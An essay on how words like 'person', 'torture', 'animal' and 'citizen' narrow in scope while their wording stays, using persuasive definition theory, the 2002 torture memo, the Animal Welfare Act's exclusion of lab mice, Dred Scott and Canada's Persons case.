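# How moral words keep their wording while their scope narrows: the case of personhood

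## What it means for a moral word to stay while its scope shrinks

Most moral rules and laws use a general word, such as "person", "human being" or "citizen", for the beings they protect. The word can stay in use while views about whom it covers change. For example, a society can keep the rule "no person may be killed" in its constitution for two centuries, teach it in schools and mean it sincerely, yet stop counting some beings as persons over the same period. The rule then forbids fewer killings, although its wording hasn't changed.

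The list of persons has changed before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, people in the past routinely denied moral standing, or full moral standing, to foreigners, racial minorities, women and the physically disabled. The list has since grown to include those groups. It can also shrink while the wording of the rule stays the same, and a reader who checks only the wording will not notice.

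### Extension, criteria and status

A word's extension, or scope, is the set of things it applies to. Its criteria are the features a thing must have for the word to apply. Either can change without the other. If a society holds that persons are beings with souls and then concludes that some group has no souls, it has narrowed the extension of "person" but kept the criteria. Another society might change its test from having a soul to being able to speak and still count exactly the same individuals as persons.

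Whether either society has changed what the word *means* depends on one's theory of meaning, but we can describe the change without settling that question. Kitsik (2025) does this for the reverse process, the widening of words for problems, in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*. She describes how people use a term and which uses they accept from others, and leaves open whether its meaning has also shifted.

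A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The bioethics chapter *moral status* splits this into two conditions: moral agents have obligations about how they treat the being, and they have those obligations for the being's sake. A painting fails the second condition because it has no interests to promote or set back. People may have a duty not to slash it, but they owe that duty to its owner or to the public.

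Some philosophers hold that moral status comes in degrees, and they often call the holders of the highest degree "moral persons". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the core of this rank is a very strong presumption against destroying a being, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer. The presumption can give way, perhaps when a very large number of lives are at stake. Ordinarily, though, nobody may kill one person to save several others, and the pleasure that somebody would get from a killing does not count as a reason at all. Some philosophers add a strong reason to help the being and a strong reason to treat it fairly. (Utilitarians can do without the rank. For them, to count morally is to have one's welfare enter the sum of consequences, so exclusion means that somebody leaves it out.)

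Most people give the highest moral status to all conscious human beings from birth on, including infants and adults with severe cognitive impairments. Philosophers who base moral status on mental capacities have had great trouble justifying this view. People disagree about the status of fetuses, humans incapable of consciousness, and great apes.

"Person" also has a legal sense. According to *Legal Personhood*, lawyers most often understand legal persons as beings that hold rights or duties under some legal system, or at least could hold rights. Human beings are natural persons and corporations are artificial ones. Sakr (2025), in *Not all persons are persons, yet some non-persons are persons*, adds ships and charities, and blames much confusion in bioethics on sliding from one sense to the other. A woman with advanced dementia may lose legal capacity, so that the law adjusts how others decide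 for her, but on Sakr's view she remains the same moral person.

Sakr also holds that political and cultural considerations always shape legal recognition but do not shape moral personhood. That may be true of the status itself, but societies have refused to call some groups persons, so these considerations must have shaped how the word is used.

The double sense also makes simple counts misleading. If a country registers a thousand new companies and stops recognising a hundred human beings as legal persons, its total number of legal persons still goes up.

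### Three kinds of shrinkage, with numbers

In a hypothetical world of 100 beings, 90 count as persons. Each person has six protections, which might be safeguards against killing, experimentation and cruelty, and claims to aid, fair shares and a hearing in court. This situation can get worse in at least three ways, and the table gives them working labels. Linguists use "narrowing" in a closely related sense, while the other two labels are coinages.

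| | Beings | Persons | Share | Protections per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 90 | 90% | 6 |
| Narrowing | 100 | 80 | 80% | 6 |
| Relative narrowing | 200 | 90 | 45% | 6 |
| Weakened protection | 100 | 90 | 90% | 3 |

When a moral word's scope narrows, the word stays in use but applies to fewer beings. If the count falls from 90 to 80 in this way, the ten who drop out still exist. Ten deaths would lower the count by the same amount, but nobody would have been excluded. The net figure can mislead, because fifteen departures and five arrivals also bring it to 80. If ten beings leave while ten others join, the count stays at 90, although ten have lost everything that the word gave them. *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*, a forum post that summarises an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, raises the possibility that much supposed moral progress looks like this, with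 some groups being included as others are excluded.

The evidence there consists of selected examples, some of them contested. Whether someone sees the acceptance of abortion as narrowing the list or correcting an error depends on whether they think fetuses ever belonged on it, and counting examples cannot settle that disagreement.

In relative narrowing, a word still covers everyone it covered before, but it covers a smaller share of the candidates. Suppose "person" covers 90 of 100 beings, and then a hundred more appear, none of whom count as persons. The word now covers 45 per cent of the candidates instead of 90. Whether that drop matters depends on what the newcomers are like. If they are boulders, it doesn't matter. If they have every feature that qualified the original 90, then people are applying the old criteria inconsistently or have added a new one without mentioning it. The difficult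 cases are those where the newcomers have only some of the features, or where nobody can tell whether they have them.

When protection weakens, a being is still called a person, but that status brings fewer protections. The number of persons stays at 90. If we count the six protections as equal, which is a crude assumption, those 90 persons held 540 protections in total at the start and now hold 270. Narrowing reduces the total only to 480, but the whole loss falls on the ten beings who are no longer counted as persons, whereas weakening affects all 90.

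Narrowing other words in the rule can also reduce its protection. If we keep the meaning of "person" but read "killed" to exclude letting someone die, the rule still covers every person but protects them from less. Among the controversies over moral status, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a past practice in the United States of allowing infants with Down syndrome to die, which did not break the rule on this reading of "killed".

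A commenter under the Gwern summary draws a similar distinction about the moral circle, the set of beings that a person or society treats as deserving moral concern. If the circle means the beings that could be objects of concern at all, the commenter expects groups to fall out of it only rarely in present-day Western societies. If it means how much concern they actually get, the commenter expects it to grow and shrink almost constantly. The commenter offers no data for either expectation. Still, the distinction explains how two people can argue about whether the circle is shrinking while they measure different things. "Actual concern" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to attitudes, effort or treatment.

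How someone should be treated is a poor guide to their moral status. A parent who kills her own child arguably does something worse than a stranger would, but her child does not have a higher moral status than other children. Someone can also be protected without having full moral status. Some philosophers might say that certain humans lack it but that everyone should treat them as if they had it, because an unclear threshold would endanger other humans who do have it. The humans without full status would then be protected for other people's sake, and only while those people were in danger.

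### How ordinary words narrow, and why "person" is different

Words often narrow in meaning without anyone objecting. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield listed nine classes of meaning change in 1933, and *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (Kutuzov, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2018) describes narrowing and broadening as one of his complementary pairs. "Meat", for example, comes from Old English *mete*, which meant food in general. Kyff (2026), in *One Man's 'Meat' Is Another Man's Boysenberry*, notes that the broad sense survived well into the 1700s, and that the "funeral baked meats" in *Hamlet* were bread, cakes and pies. Shakespeare's wording hasn't changed, but a modern audience is likely to picture a roast.

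According to the Wordorigins entry *deer* (2024), "deer" in Old English meant any four-legged animal, usually a wild one, and could include fabulous beasts. In a homily from the end of the tenth century, Ælfric of Eynsham has Christ say that "deer have holes, and birds have nests". The Normans then brought "beast" and "animal" into English. Speakers did not need a third word for the same thing, and "deer" narrowed to the one family of animals it covers today.

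eCampusOntario's *Semantic change*, a chapter of a linguistics textbook, describes a more gradual path, with an intermediate stage at which the word covered wild mammals, especially those that people hunted. In German, the related word *Tier* still means any animal.

The same chapter contains a thought experiment close to the moral case, in which every English word for people narrows to royalty, so that "woman" means only a queen and "person" only a royal person. The example is meant to explain why whole families of words seldom narrow together. Speakers would find it hard to talk about everyone else and would need further changes to the language to make that possible again. The chapter treats such a change in a single word as unproblematic. That is reasonable as a point about communication, but if "person" alone narrowed in this way, the rule "no person may be killed" would protect only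 royalty.

When "deer" stopped covering foxes, foxes were no worse off, because English speakers had other words for them and the change gave nobody new permission to harm them. If "person" stops covering commoners, speakers can still call them "commoners" or "humans", but a rule that protects only persons no longer protects them. Kitsik makes a related point about words such as "sexual harassment". Because speakers are inventive, a change in the scope of these words does little to help or hinder communication, but it can affect which problems a community prioritizes when it allocates money, time and space. A change in the scope of "person" matters more, because a duty depends on the word.

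On the definition of moral status above, duties attach to beings rather than words, so if commoners have moral status, they have it whatever anyone calls them. But courts and ordinary people apply a written rule by asking who falls under its terms, and a being outside those terms has to rely on someone recognising the duty without the rule's help. A speaker who redefines "person" while keeping the word's prestige (philosophers call this a persuasive definition) can therefore change whom the rule covers without arguing against the rule.

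### Euphemism, open repeal and concept creep

A euphemism changes the word for a thing without changing the thing. "Toilet" once referred to a cloth, then became a polite name for a room. When it started to sound crude, people replaced it with "bathroom" and "restroom", and later with "facilities". Linguists call such a chain of replacements a euphemism cycle or treadmill, as eCampusOntario explains. An official who writes "removed" instead of "killed" is using a euphemism. If he keeps writing "killed" and "person" but no longer counts the victims as persons, he has narrowed the meaning of "person". A search for suspicious new vocabulary would find "removed" but not the narrowed use of "person".

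Openly abandoning a value differs from narrowing its scope. A parliament that repeals the rule, or adds "except traitors", gives up some or all of the protection in public, and opponents can quote the amendment in their objections, which they can't do when the scope narrows but the wording stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people now rarely deny the status of cognitively unimpaired adults explicitly and on principle, so a search for explicit denials would find little, whether or not any narrowing was under way.

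Researchers have also studied the reverse process, in which a concept's scope widens. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam described a gradual widening of harm-related concepts such as abuse, bullying, prejudice and trauma, and named it concept creep. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) distinguishes horizontal creep, in which a concept takes in new kinds of case, from vertical creep, in which it takes in milder ones. In the 1970s "bullying" referred to aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. The word has since spread horizontally to adults in workplaces, shunning and online abuse, and vertically to acts that are unintended, happen once or target an equal.

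The evidence for creep is uneven. A study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018 found that some harm concepts had broadened; "addiction", for instance, shifted from substances towards behaviours such as gaming. Evidence for the vertical form is weaker, and *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) calls it mixed. In *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?* (2023), Xiao, Baes and colleagues expected the words around "anxiety" and "depression" to have become milder since 1970, but found that they had become more severe, which the researchers attributed to more clinical writing about both. They also provide the nearest existing term for the opposite vertical change, in which a concept comes to exclude its milder cases, calling it "concept deflation or contraction".

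When one concept widens, its opposite can narrow. Kitsik cites university campuses, where a growing range of things counts as a threat, so fewer situations count as safe. The narrowing of "safe" has given students more grounds for complaint. When "person" narrows, the excluded beings lose grounds for complaint, because killing them no longer counts as killing a person. Whether a word widens or narrows therefore does not show whether concern has grown or shrunk.

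The fact that a moral word's scope has shrunk doesn't show whether the change was good. Haslam and colleagues say concept creep has drawn attention to neglected suffering, but they also report the worry that it trivialises severe harms. Judging a shrinking list of persons requires the same caution, since the earlier list may have been too long.

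## Redefining a word while keeping its moral force

The American philosopher Charles L. Stevenson gave the classic account of what he called persuasive definition (*Persuasive Definitions*, 1938). A persuasive definition changes what a familiar word describes while keeping the feeling it carries roughly the same. The speaker uses this change, knowingly or not, to redirect what people care about.

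The account depends on separating a word's descriptive meaning, which tells the listener what a thing is like, from its emotive meaning, which is its tendency to express the speaker's feelings and stir the listener's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes a rough way to tell them apart by comparing the word with a neutral phrase that has the same descriptive meaning. If "democracy" sounds better than "government where rule is by popular vote", the extra praise is part of the word's emotive meaning and could survive a change in what the word describes.

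Stevenson was an emotivist, meaning he thought moral language mainly expresses and influences attitudes. His account of definitions doesn't depend on that theory. Aberdein (1997), in *Persuasive Definition*, restates the account using the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between a word's sense and its tone. This version assumes only that words can convey approval or disapproval beyond what they describe.

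### How "culture" changed hands

Stevenson's main example is an imaginary community in which "cultured" at first meant only widely read and acquainted with the arts. People admired those qualities, so the word came to sound like praise. Speakers then began using it to compliment people who had only some of those qualities, and eventually nobody was sure exactly who counted as cultured.

One member of the community valued reading only because it could develop imaginative sensitivity. He announced that this sensitivity was the "real" meaning of "culture", although nobody had used the word in quite that way before. By then people were so used to admiring culture that they kept admiring it when the criteria changed, and the word was vague enough that the new criteria seemed natural. Their admiration moved from well-read people without much sensitivity to sensitive people who had read little,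 and he never had to show that sensitivity deserved it more than reading did.

Stevenson turned the example into a dispute about a friend in his 1944 book *Ethics and Language*, and Walton reproduces it in *Persuasive Definitions and Public Policy Arguments*. One speaker says the friend lacks culture because he has little formal education, builds clumsy sentences and makes obvious literary references. The other accepts most of this but says that education and polish are the "empty shell" of culture. He says culture in the true sense means imaginative sensitivity and originality, which the friend has. The two agree about the friend's schooling and both think culture is a good thing, so the second speaker only has to change the criteria for culture.

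The "culture" definition brings some people in and excludes others, whereas Stevenson's example of "poet" only narrows the word. Some nineteenth-century critics used "poet" so strictly that they said Alexander Pope was "not a poet", which encouraged readers to disregard him. Stevenson thought the critics may have noticed something that most poetry has and Pope's lacks. A reader has to know Pope's work to decide whether that was a good enough reason to stop calling him a poet.

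Walton, drawing on a summary by Aomi, lists four conditions for a persuasive definition to succeed. The word must have a strong emotive meaning and a vague descriptive one, naive listeners must not notice that the descriptive meaning has changed, and the emotive meaning must stay the same. Spinoza's use of "God" met the first condition but failed the third. He applied the word to the single substance he believed everything consists of, a change so abrupt that orthodox readers noticed it at once and called him an atheist.

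Stevenson also described the opposite device, which he later named quasi-definition. It changes the attitude a word expresses but keeps its descriptive meaning. Instead of redefining "culture", the reformer could have said that culture is only fool's gold and that imaginative sensitivity is the true metal. "Culture" would still mean wide reading, but it would sound less like praise. *The Argumentative Structure of Persuasive Definitions* (Macagno and Walton 2008) gives the example of "blackguard", which a speaker can turn into praise without changing whom it describes. If someone persuaded a society that being a person is nothing special, the word would probably still cover the same individuals, but they would be less protected.

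### The inference from a definition to a loss of protection

When a rule contains the redefined word, the definition can remove a being from the rule's protection in five steps:

1. No F may be killed.
2. Properly understood, an F is a being with feature C.
3. This being lacks C.
4. So this being is not an F.
5. So the rule does not protect it.

Suppose that people accepted the first step when they counted 90 beings as Fs, and that the definition in the second fits only 80 of them. If it is wrong to kill any of the 90, it is wrong to kill any of the 80. Anyone who believed the old rule will therefore agree with the same sentence in its new sense, and nothing about it will seem false. (A definition that stretched to 110 beings would commit people to more than they had agreed to, which they would be more likely to notice.)

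The last step equivocates on "the rule." In its new sense, the sentence states a rule about 80 beings, and that rule does not protect the other ten. But the rule that people accepted covered 90, and it still forbids killing those ten. Because the same sentence now expresses both rules, a conclusion about the narrower one is mistaken for a conclusion about the wider one.

The last step, concluding that the being may be killed, also needs the premise that only Fs are protected, since another rule might protect the being even if this one does not. A speaker who stated that premise would invite an argument. Criminal law comes close to supplying the premise, because an act that no statute forbids is ordinarily not a crime. A new definition can therefore make a punishable act lawful without anyone having to defend the act.

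This makes redefinition easier than open repeal, which would probably have to win a vote among people who think killing the ten is wrong. A smaller group, such as a government office or a drafting committee, can write a definition, and it looks like a technical matter. The people who introduce it can also keep using the old rule to condemn others who break it. Stevenson added that a successful definition lasts because it becomes part of how people ordinarily speak.

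A speaker who only wants to draw a distinction doesn't need the old word. Stevenson did not count a definition as persuasive when the speaker added that they didn't care which word listeners used. Aberdein similarly demands that the speaker explain why the new sense belongs to the disputed word rather than to a newly coined one. Somebody who thinks that feature C matters can speak of "C-beings" and argue, without relying on the prestige of the word "person", that only they deserve protection.

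### "Torture" in August 2002

The US torture statute covers conduct "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering". On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the executive branch what the law allows, completed a memo on the statute for White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales. The memo went out under the name of the office's head, Jay Bybee, but his deputy John Yoo had drafted most of it, according to the department's ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility.

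Bybee and Yoo held that physical pain was "severe" only if it matched the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". They left the statute's prohibition alone but raised the threshold for "severe" in its definition of torture. Under their reading, the statute still protected the same people, but interrogators could do more to them.

The argument follows the same steps as the general form. Nobody may torture, torture requires pain at the level of organ failure, and a given technique causes less pain than that, so the technique is not torture. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The OLC's Opinions* records the lawyers' conclusions that an act could be cruel, inhuman or degrading and still fall outside the statute, and that necessity or self-defence might justify methods that did violate it. An interrogator who pleads necessity can admit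 that he tortured someone and ask to be excused, whereas one who relies on the definition denies that what he did was torture.

A person could accept the new threshold and still condemn torture as strongly as before. When the United States was preparing to ratify the international convention against torture, a 1988 Senate treaty document called torture "an abhorrent practice", and the Office of Legal Counsel itself quoted those words in December 2004. An official who had read Bybee's memo could repeat them sincerely and mean by "torture" only the infliction of pain like that of organ failure, while his audience understood the word in its ordinary sense. Listeners would miss the change not because of vagueness, as in Stevenson's example, but because the memo was confidential until someone leaked it to the press in June 2004.

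The office withdrew the memo that month and replaced it on 30 December. The new opinion (Office of Legal Counsel, 2004) widened the scope of "torture" again on paper. It rejected the organ-failure standard and held that the statute also covers severe physical suffering, as distinct from severe physical pain.

It is less clear how much changed in practice. A second memo of 1 August 2002, which the Los Angeles Times' *New ’02 torture memo disclosed* describes, had approved the CIA's harsh interrogation techniques one by one. According to the ACLU's *OLC Memo*, an archive entry on the December 2004 opinion, the office did not believe that its disagreements with the earlier memo would change the conclusions. Perhaps the techniques would have been allowed under either definition, in which case the organ-failure standard gave interrogators more leeway than they needed. Or perhaps the office applied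 the wider definition so leniently that its scope stayed narrow in practice. We can't tell which from the text of the two definitions.

### "Animal" in the Animal Welfare Act

The US Animal Welfare Act sets standards for the treatment of animals in laboratories, exhibitions and parts of the animal trade. Since 1970 its definition of "animal" has named dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits, and has let the Secretary of Agriculture add other warm-blooded animals used for research, exhibition or as pets. In 2002 Congress amended the definition to exclude birds, rats of the genus *Rattus* and mice of the genus *Mus* bred for research. Most mammals in American laboratories are mice and rats.

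The Department of Agriculture's regulations had excluded laboratory rats, mice and birds since the early 1970s, so the 2002 amendment to the Animal Welfare Act ended no protection that inspectors had been enforcing, although comparing the statute before and after suggests that it did. The amendment changed who could reverse the exclusion. Until then, the Secretary could have done so with a new regulation, and in 2000 the department had settled a lawsuit by agreeing to start work on one. After the amendment, only Congress could bring research-bred mice under the Act, by changing the law again.

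This case differs from Stevenson's because "animal" in the Act is a technical term that brings legal duties of care rather than admiration. Nobody had to be persuaded that a mouse is not an animal, and scientists who designed mouse experiments still called them animal research. Congress also made the change in a public law, which brings it close to open repeal. The main risk of confusion comes from the Act's title, since a reader who knows only that the United States has an Animal Welfare Act will probably assume it covers laboratory mice.

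The criterion is odd if the Act's purpose is welfare. Two mice can be alike in everything that affects how much they suffer, yet the Act excludes one of them because of the purpose it was bred for. Someone might defend the exclusion by citing cost or other rules that already apply. For example, laboratories funded by the US Public Health Service must follow a policy that covers all live vertebrates. But these reasons concern inspection and paperwork, and do not show that mice matter less. Legislators use the same drafting technique when they exclude AI systems from the legal definition of "person", and their reasons also need separate examination.

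### Whether every definition persuades

One objection is that every useful definition of a contested word persuades, so the label "persuasive definition" doesn't distinguish some definitions from others. Macagno and Walton attribute a strong version of this objection to Schiappa, who holds that definitions always frame a situation in a way that serves some goal. For example, calling sanctions against Cuba a "quarantine" presents them as a treatment instead of an act of war. Even describing a felled tree as an object rotated from vertical to horizontal is slanted, because it discourages people from caring that the tree was cut down.

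ICAR's *Persuasive Definition*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, applies the objection to Stevenson's own example. The first speaker uses the traditional definition of "culture" to deny that the friend is cultured, just as the second uses a new one to say that he is. Each is trying to influence the other, yet Stevenson calls only the second speaker's definition persuasive. By the same reasoning, somebody who defends an older and longer list of persons is also using a definition to persuade.

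Stevenson had conceded much of this. He wrote of the word "justice" that "To choose a meaning is to take sides in a social struggle", and he said that pointing out persuasion is not condemning it. Macagno and Walton go further and treat a persuasive definition as a set of unstated arguments. In the dispute about the friend, the first argument classifies him as cultured because he has imaginative sensitivity and whoever has that is cultured. The second applies a value, that culture deserves admiration, to conclude that he deserves admiration. Once these arguments are written out, a listener can ask the speaker to support each premise, and the two sides can find out whether they disagree about the classification or the value.

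The torture memo does badly when examined this way. Bybee and Yoo could agree with their critics that torture is wrong, so the dispute is over the classifying premise, that only pain like that of organ failure is severe. The memo drew that comparison from health-benefit statutes that mention severe pain as a possible sign of a medical emergency. Those statutes help decide when a patient qualifies for emergency care but give little guidance on how much pain an interrogator may deliberately cause. One can reject the definition for that reason alone, without objecting that it is persuasive.

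Burgess-Jackson's general test for legitimate redefinition, which Aberdein examines, lets a definition settle borderline cases but not reclassify clear ones. Aberdein objects that a new theory can turn a clear case into a borderline one. A philosopher who argues that infants are not persons makes their status contested, and can then present his definition as settling it. Capacity tests in bioethics raise this problem. Aberdein would instead require speakers to make clear which theory their definition comes from and to justify the new use to their listeners. He accepts a remark attributed to Gandhi, that in a true victory the defeated do not hate the victor, because anyone can recognise it as a proposal and work out the argument behind it. Bybee's memo set out its reasoning for Gonzales, but the public had no chance to assess it before the leak.

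People in a moral dispute may still run out of reasons to offer. Stevenson imagined two people arguing over whether a law is just. One calls a law just if it leads to consequences A and B, the other if it leads to B and C. They find that the law leads to A and B but not to C, so each is right by his own definition, and they still disagree. More facts can help, since the second person may learn that C has further effects he dislikes and give up his definition. But if both know everything relevant and their attitudes still differ, Stevenson thought that only exhortation remained. Macagno and Walton reject his view that emotive meaning is subjective, and on their account the parties can still argue about the values themselves.

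## Reading an unchanged legal text more narrowly

A text can lose scope without anyone proposing a new definition if an interpreter says it was never meant to cover certain beings. Bybee and Yoo proposed a new threshold for "severe" pain, which critics could compare with the statute once they had seen it. A judge who rules that "no person may be killed" was only ever meant to protect landowners proposes nothing new, because he claims to report what the rule has always meant. Tenants lose their protection if he is wrong, but if he is right, the rule never covered them and his ruling changes nothing.

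### What a text means and what its authors expected

In constitutional law, Solum (2023), in *Original Expected Applications Redux*, distinguishes the content a text communicates, the cases that content covers, and people's beliefs about which cases it covers. When Americans adopted a right to bear "arms" in 1791, they may have pictured flintlock pistols, muskets and swords. Nobody had a belief about revolvers, which did not exist. But if "arm" meant roughly a weapon that one person can carry, a revolver is an arm by the same unchanged criteria.

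Solum gives two reasons why only the meaning should bind later judges. The first is that conventions and legislatures ratified a text, not anyone's expectations. The second is that expectations differ from person to person, most participants probably had none about most questions, and there is no agreed way to combine them. The law professor Jack Balkin had already argued in *Abortion and Original Meaning* (2006) that interpreters owe fidelity to the original meaning and its underlying principles but not to the applications people expected.

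The first argument for following expectations is that they are evidence of what a rule means. If everybody who adopted a rule thought it allowed something, a reading that forbids it needs a good explanation. Solum accepts this but points out that drafters can misjudge what their own rules imply. Expectations may also restrain judges. Words such as "equal" and "cruel" settle little by themselves, so a judge who ignores what the drafters expected may fill the gap with his own values. A critic of Balkin at Law & Liberty makes this objection, and McGinnis, replying to Balkin's article, remarked that many would once have thought it a conjuror's trick to find a right to abortion in the original meaning.

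Solum replies that historical research often shows that old words had more definite meanings than modern readers suppose. In 1791 nobody expected the ban on "cruel and unusual" punishments to end the death penalty, which was common. Yet the legal scholar John Stinneford has argued that "unusual" meant contrary to long usage. If so, a punishment that was usual in 1791 can become unusual after long disuse, and the clause would then forbid it if it is also cruel. Historical research can also narrow a clause, as with "due process of law", which Solum thinks originally meant something much narrower than modern courts take it to mean.

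Suppose the people who wrote a rule about persons thought a certain group lacked reason. If "person" meant a being with reason and they were wrong about the group, the rule covered its members from the start, whatever its drafters expected. If "person" meant a member of the drafters' own group, correcting the mistake does not change whom the rule covers. It can be hard to establish which meaning an actual word had, and philosophers' theories of reference disagree about what would settle it. But a judge who looks only at what the drafters expected will exclude the group either way.

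### Taney's reading of "all men"

The best-known American example is the Supreme Court's 1857 decision in *Dred Scott v. Sandford*. Scott's owner, an army surgeon, had taken him from Missouri to Illinois and then to Fort Snelling, in territory where Congress had prohibited slavery, before bringing him back. Scott later sued John Sandford, who claimed to own him and his family, in federal court. The court could hear the case only if the two men were citizens of different states. Sandford objected that Scott could not be a citizen because his ancestors were Africans sold as slaves.

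Chief Justice Roger Taney agreed with Sandford, and his conclusion covered free Black people whose ancestors had been slaves as well as people still in slavery. Since the Constitution did not define "citizen", he asked who had belonged to the American people when the states adopted it. He took the Declaration of Independence of 1776 as evidence. Its statement that "all men are created equal", he conceded, "would seem to embrace the whole human family", and readers in 1857 would understand a similar document that way. He then called it "too clear for dispute" that the authors had not meant to include enslaved Africans. His argument runs as follows:

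1. If "all men" included Black people, the founders' conduct flagrantly contradicted their principles.
2. The founders were honourable men, incapable of asserting principles that they were contradicting.
3. So "all men" did not include Black people.

The second step is the weak one, because people do proclaim rules that they break. Also, if we always read a principle to fit its authors' conduct, no society can violate its own principles. Any mistreatment of a group becomes evidence that the principle never covered that group, and the evidence looks stronger the more widespread the mistreatment is.

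Conduct is some evidence of how people understood their words. If a society forbids killing persons but hangs murderers in public without embarrassment, its members probably take the rule to have an exception. But to distinguish an exception from a violation, we need to know more than that the hangings happened. For example, we need to know whether anyone objected, or whether anyone tried to write the exception into the rule and what happened.

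Taney had further evidence, though some of it counts against him. The Articles of Confederation, which preceded the Constitution, gave certain privileges to the "free inhabitants" of each state. He admitted that the phrase, taken generally, "would certainly include" a freed African, but denied that it did, partly because another clause based each state's quota of troops on its "white inhabitants". He also cited a 1792 militia law that enrolled every "free able-bodied white male citizen". On his account, "white" excluded Black people and "citizen" excluded foreigners. But if "citizen" had already excluded Black people, Congress would not have needed "white". The extra word suggests that "citizen" was wider, or at least that Congress was unsure of its scope.

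Taney held that no change in public feeling since the founding could justify a more generous reading of the Constitution. Anyone who thought it unjust could amend it, he argued, and a court that followed current opinion would merely reflect "the popular opinion or passion of the day". One can accept this argument and still think he was wrong about the founding period.

### Curtis's evidence from earlier practice

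Justice Benjamin Curtis dissented, and he too asked who had been citizens when the states adopted the Constitution. He found that in New Hampshire, Massachusetts, New York, New Jersey and North Carolina, free native-born people descended from African slaves had been citizens and could vote on equal terms if they met the other qualifications. New Jersey's constitution gave the vote to "all inhabitants" of full age who were worth fifty pounds. For North Carolina, he quoted a judge of the state's supreme court, who said that free people had voted there regardless of colour until an amended constitution took the vote from free men of colour. Curtis concluded that Black voters had doubtless helped decide whether to adopt the Constitution. He therefore rejected the claim that only white people had made it, and he saw no reason to think it had been made only for them.

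Curtis also cited a vote on the wording itself. On 25 June 1778, South Carolina's delegates moved to insert "white" between "free" and "inhabitants" in the Articles of Confederation. Two states voted for the amendment, eight voted against it, and one was divided. This is better evidence than the colonial statutes against interracial marriage that Taney cited, because the delegates considered the narrower phrase and rejected it.

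Without such records, we could not tell whether "citizen" had never covered free Black people and Taney was describing an old exclusion, or whether it had covered some of them and he was removing them. The wording and the result in 1857 are the same either way. Curtis's evidence supports the second history for free Black people in at least five states. It does not do so for enslaved people, since the North Carolina judge he quoted said that the law had treated slaves as property rather than persons until they were freed. So the reading that narrowed "citizen" for free Black people left enslaved people excluded, as before.

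Anyone who takes later, narrower practice as a guide to a text's original scope will conclude that the scope never changed. Taney relied on the jurist James Kent, who wrote in an 1848 edition that Black people shared civil and political rights equally with whites only in Maine. By then New York had set extra qualifications for Black voters, and North Carolina had ended their right to vote. Even if Kent described 1848 correctly, his account was not evidence of who had voted sixty years earlier. Taney also used two other later sources, an 1815 New Hampshire militia law and an 1822 Kentucky decision.

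Taney's best reply was that voting does not prove citizenship. Some states let foreigners vote before naturalisation, and women and children were citizens without a vote. Curtis agreed that citizens could lack the vote, but he considered a constitutional right to vote decisive evidence of citizenship. Taney's reply also fits poorly with his own description of citizens as the people who hold power and govern through their representatives, since a man with a constitutional right to help choose those representatives seems to meet it.

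Teaching American History's *Dred Scott v. Sandford* reports that Abraham Lincoln accused Taney of being the first person to claim that the founders had not meant to include Black people in the Declaration. That is hard to verify, but the narrow reading of "citizen" was certainly older than Taney's ruling, since he could cite the Kentucky decision and an Attorney General's opinion of 1821. His ruling gave that reading the Supreme Court's authority. Americans reversed the ruling in 1868 by changing the text, when the Fourteenth Amendment made nearly everyone born in the United States a citizen.

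### "Persons" in the Canadian Senate

Canadian women won the opposite result without any change of wording. Under section 24 of the British North America Act of 1867, which served as Canada's constitution, the Governor General summoned "qualified persons" to the Senate. In 1927 five women from Alberta, including the police magistrate Emily Murphy, petitioned the government to ask the Supreme Court of Canada whether the Governor General could summon a woman. In April 1928 all five judges ruled that he could not. The women appealed to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, which ruled in October 1929 that he could.

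The Privy Council's *Henrietta Muir Edwards and others v The Attorney General of Canada* (1929) summarises the two ways the Canadian judges had reached their answer. Chief Justice Anglin and those who agreed with him relied mainly on the common law, under which women could not hold public office. Justice Duff doubted that this rule controlled the Act, but thought that the Act's own provisions limited "persons" in section 24 to men. The Evening Post's *Barred from Seats* (1928), a New Zealand newspaper report, quoted an unnamed lawyer who thought that the judgment could equally well be used to admit women.

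The Privy Council accepted much of Anglin's history. If Parliament had opened an office to "any person" several centuries earlier, people would have taken it to mean men, but because a separate rule barred women from office, not because "person" could not include a woman. The judges therefore put the burden of proof on those who wanted to exclude women. They said the obvious answer to anyone who asked why "persons" should include women was "why should it not".

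They then looked for limits in the Act itself. Two sections gave a vote to "every male British subject" of a certain age, so the drafters knew how to exclude women. Another section allowed "any person" to use English or French in certain courts, and nobody could suppose that this meant only men. A qualifier in one place suggests that the word is broader where it is unqualified, and the same kind of inference counts against Taney's reading of the militia law.

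In the 1929 ruling that is often said to have made Canadian women persons, the judges said they were deciding only whether women were eligible for one position, not any question about women's rights. They read "person" in the same Act's language clause as including women, which means women had been persons under that clause since 1867. The accepted scope of a word can therefore differ between clauses, so a claim that "person" has narrowed should specify the clause.

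The Privy Council also described the Act as "a living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits". Taney would have objected that judges who widen a text as opinion changes may later narrow it when opinion turns. The objection has some force, and Curtis similarly warned in his dissent that once judges' theories control the text, people live under "the government of individual men". Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude someone gives some protection against this. Under that rule, Taney's concession about "the whole human family" would have required him to prove the exclusion. But the rule can include too many, because authors sometimes rely on an unstated limit.

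### When earlier practice is good evidence

The 1928 ruling removed nobody from the Senate. An archivist had searched the lists of Canada's earlier councils and assemblies down to 1867 and found no woman on any of them. By Curtis's standard, there was no earlier inclusion to lose. Yet the Privy Council gave the absence of women little weight, because custom would have stopped them from claiming a seat, so nobody would have had to decide whether they were eligible. Evidence that a group took part can show that the scope was once wider, but a lack of such evidence may mean only that nobody dared to ask whether the group was eligible.

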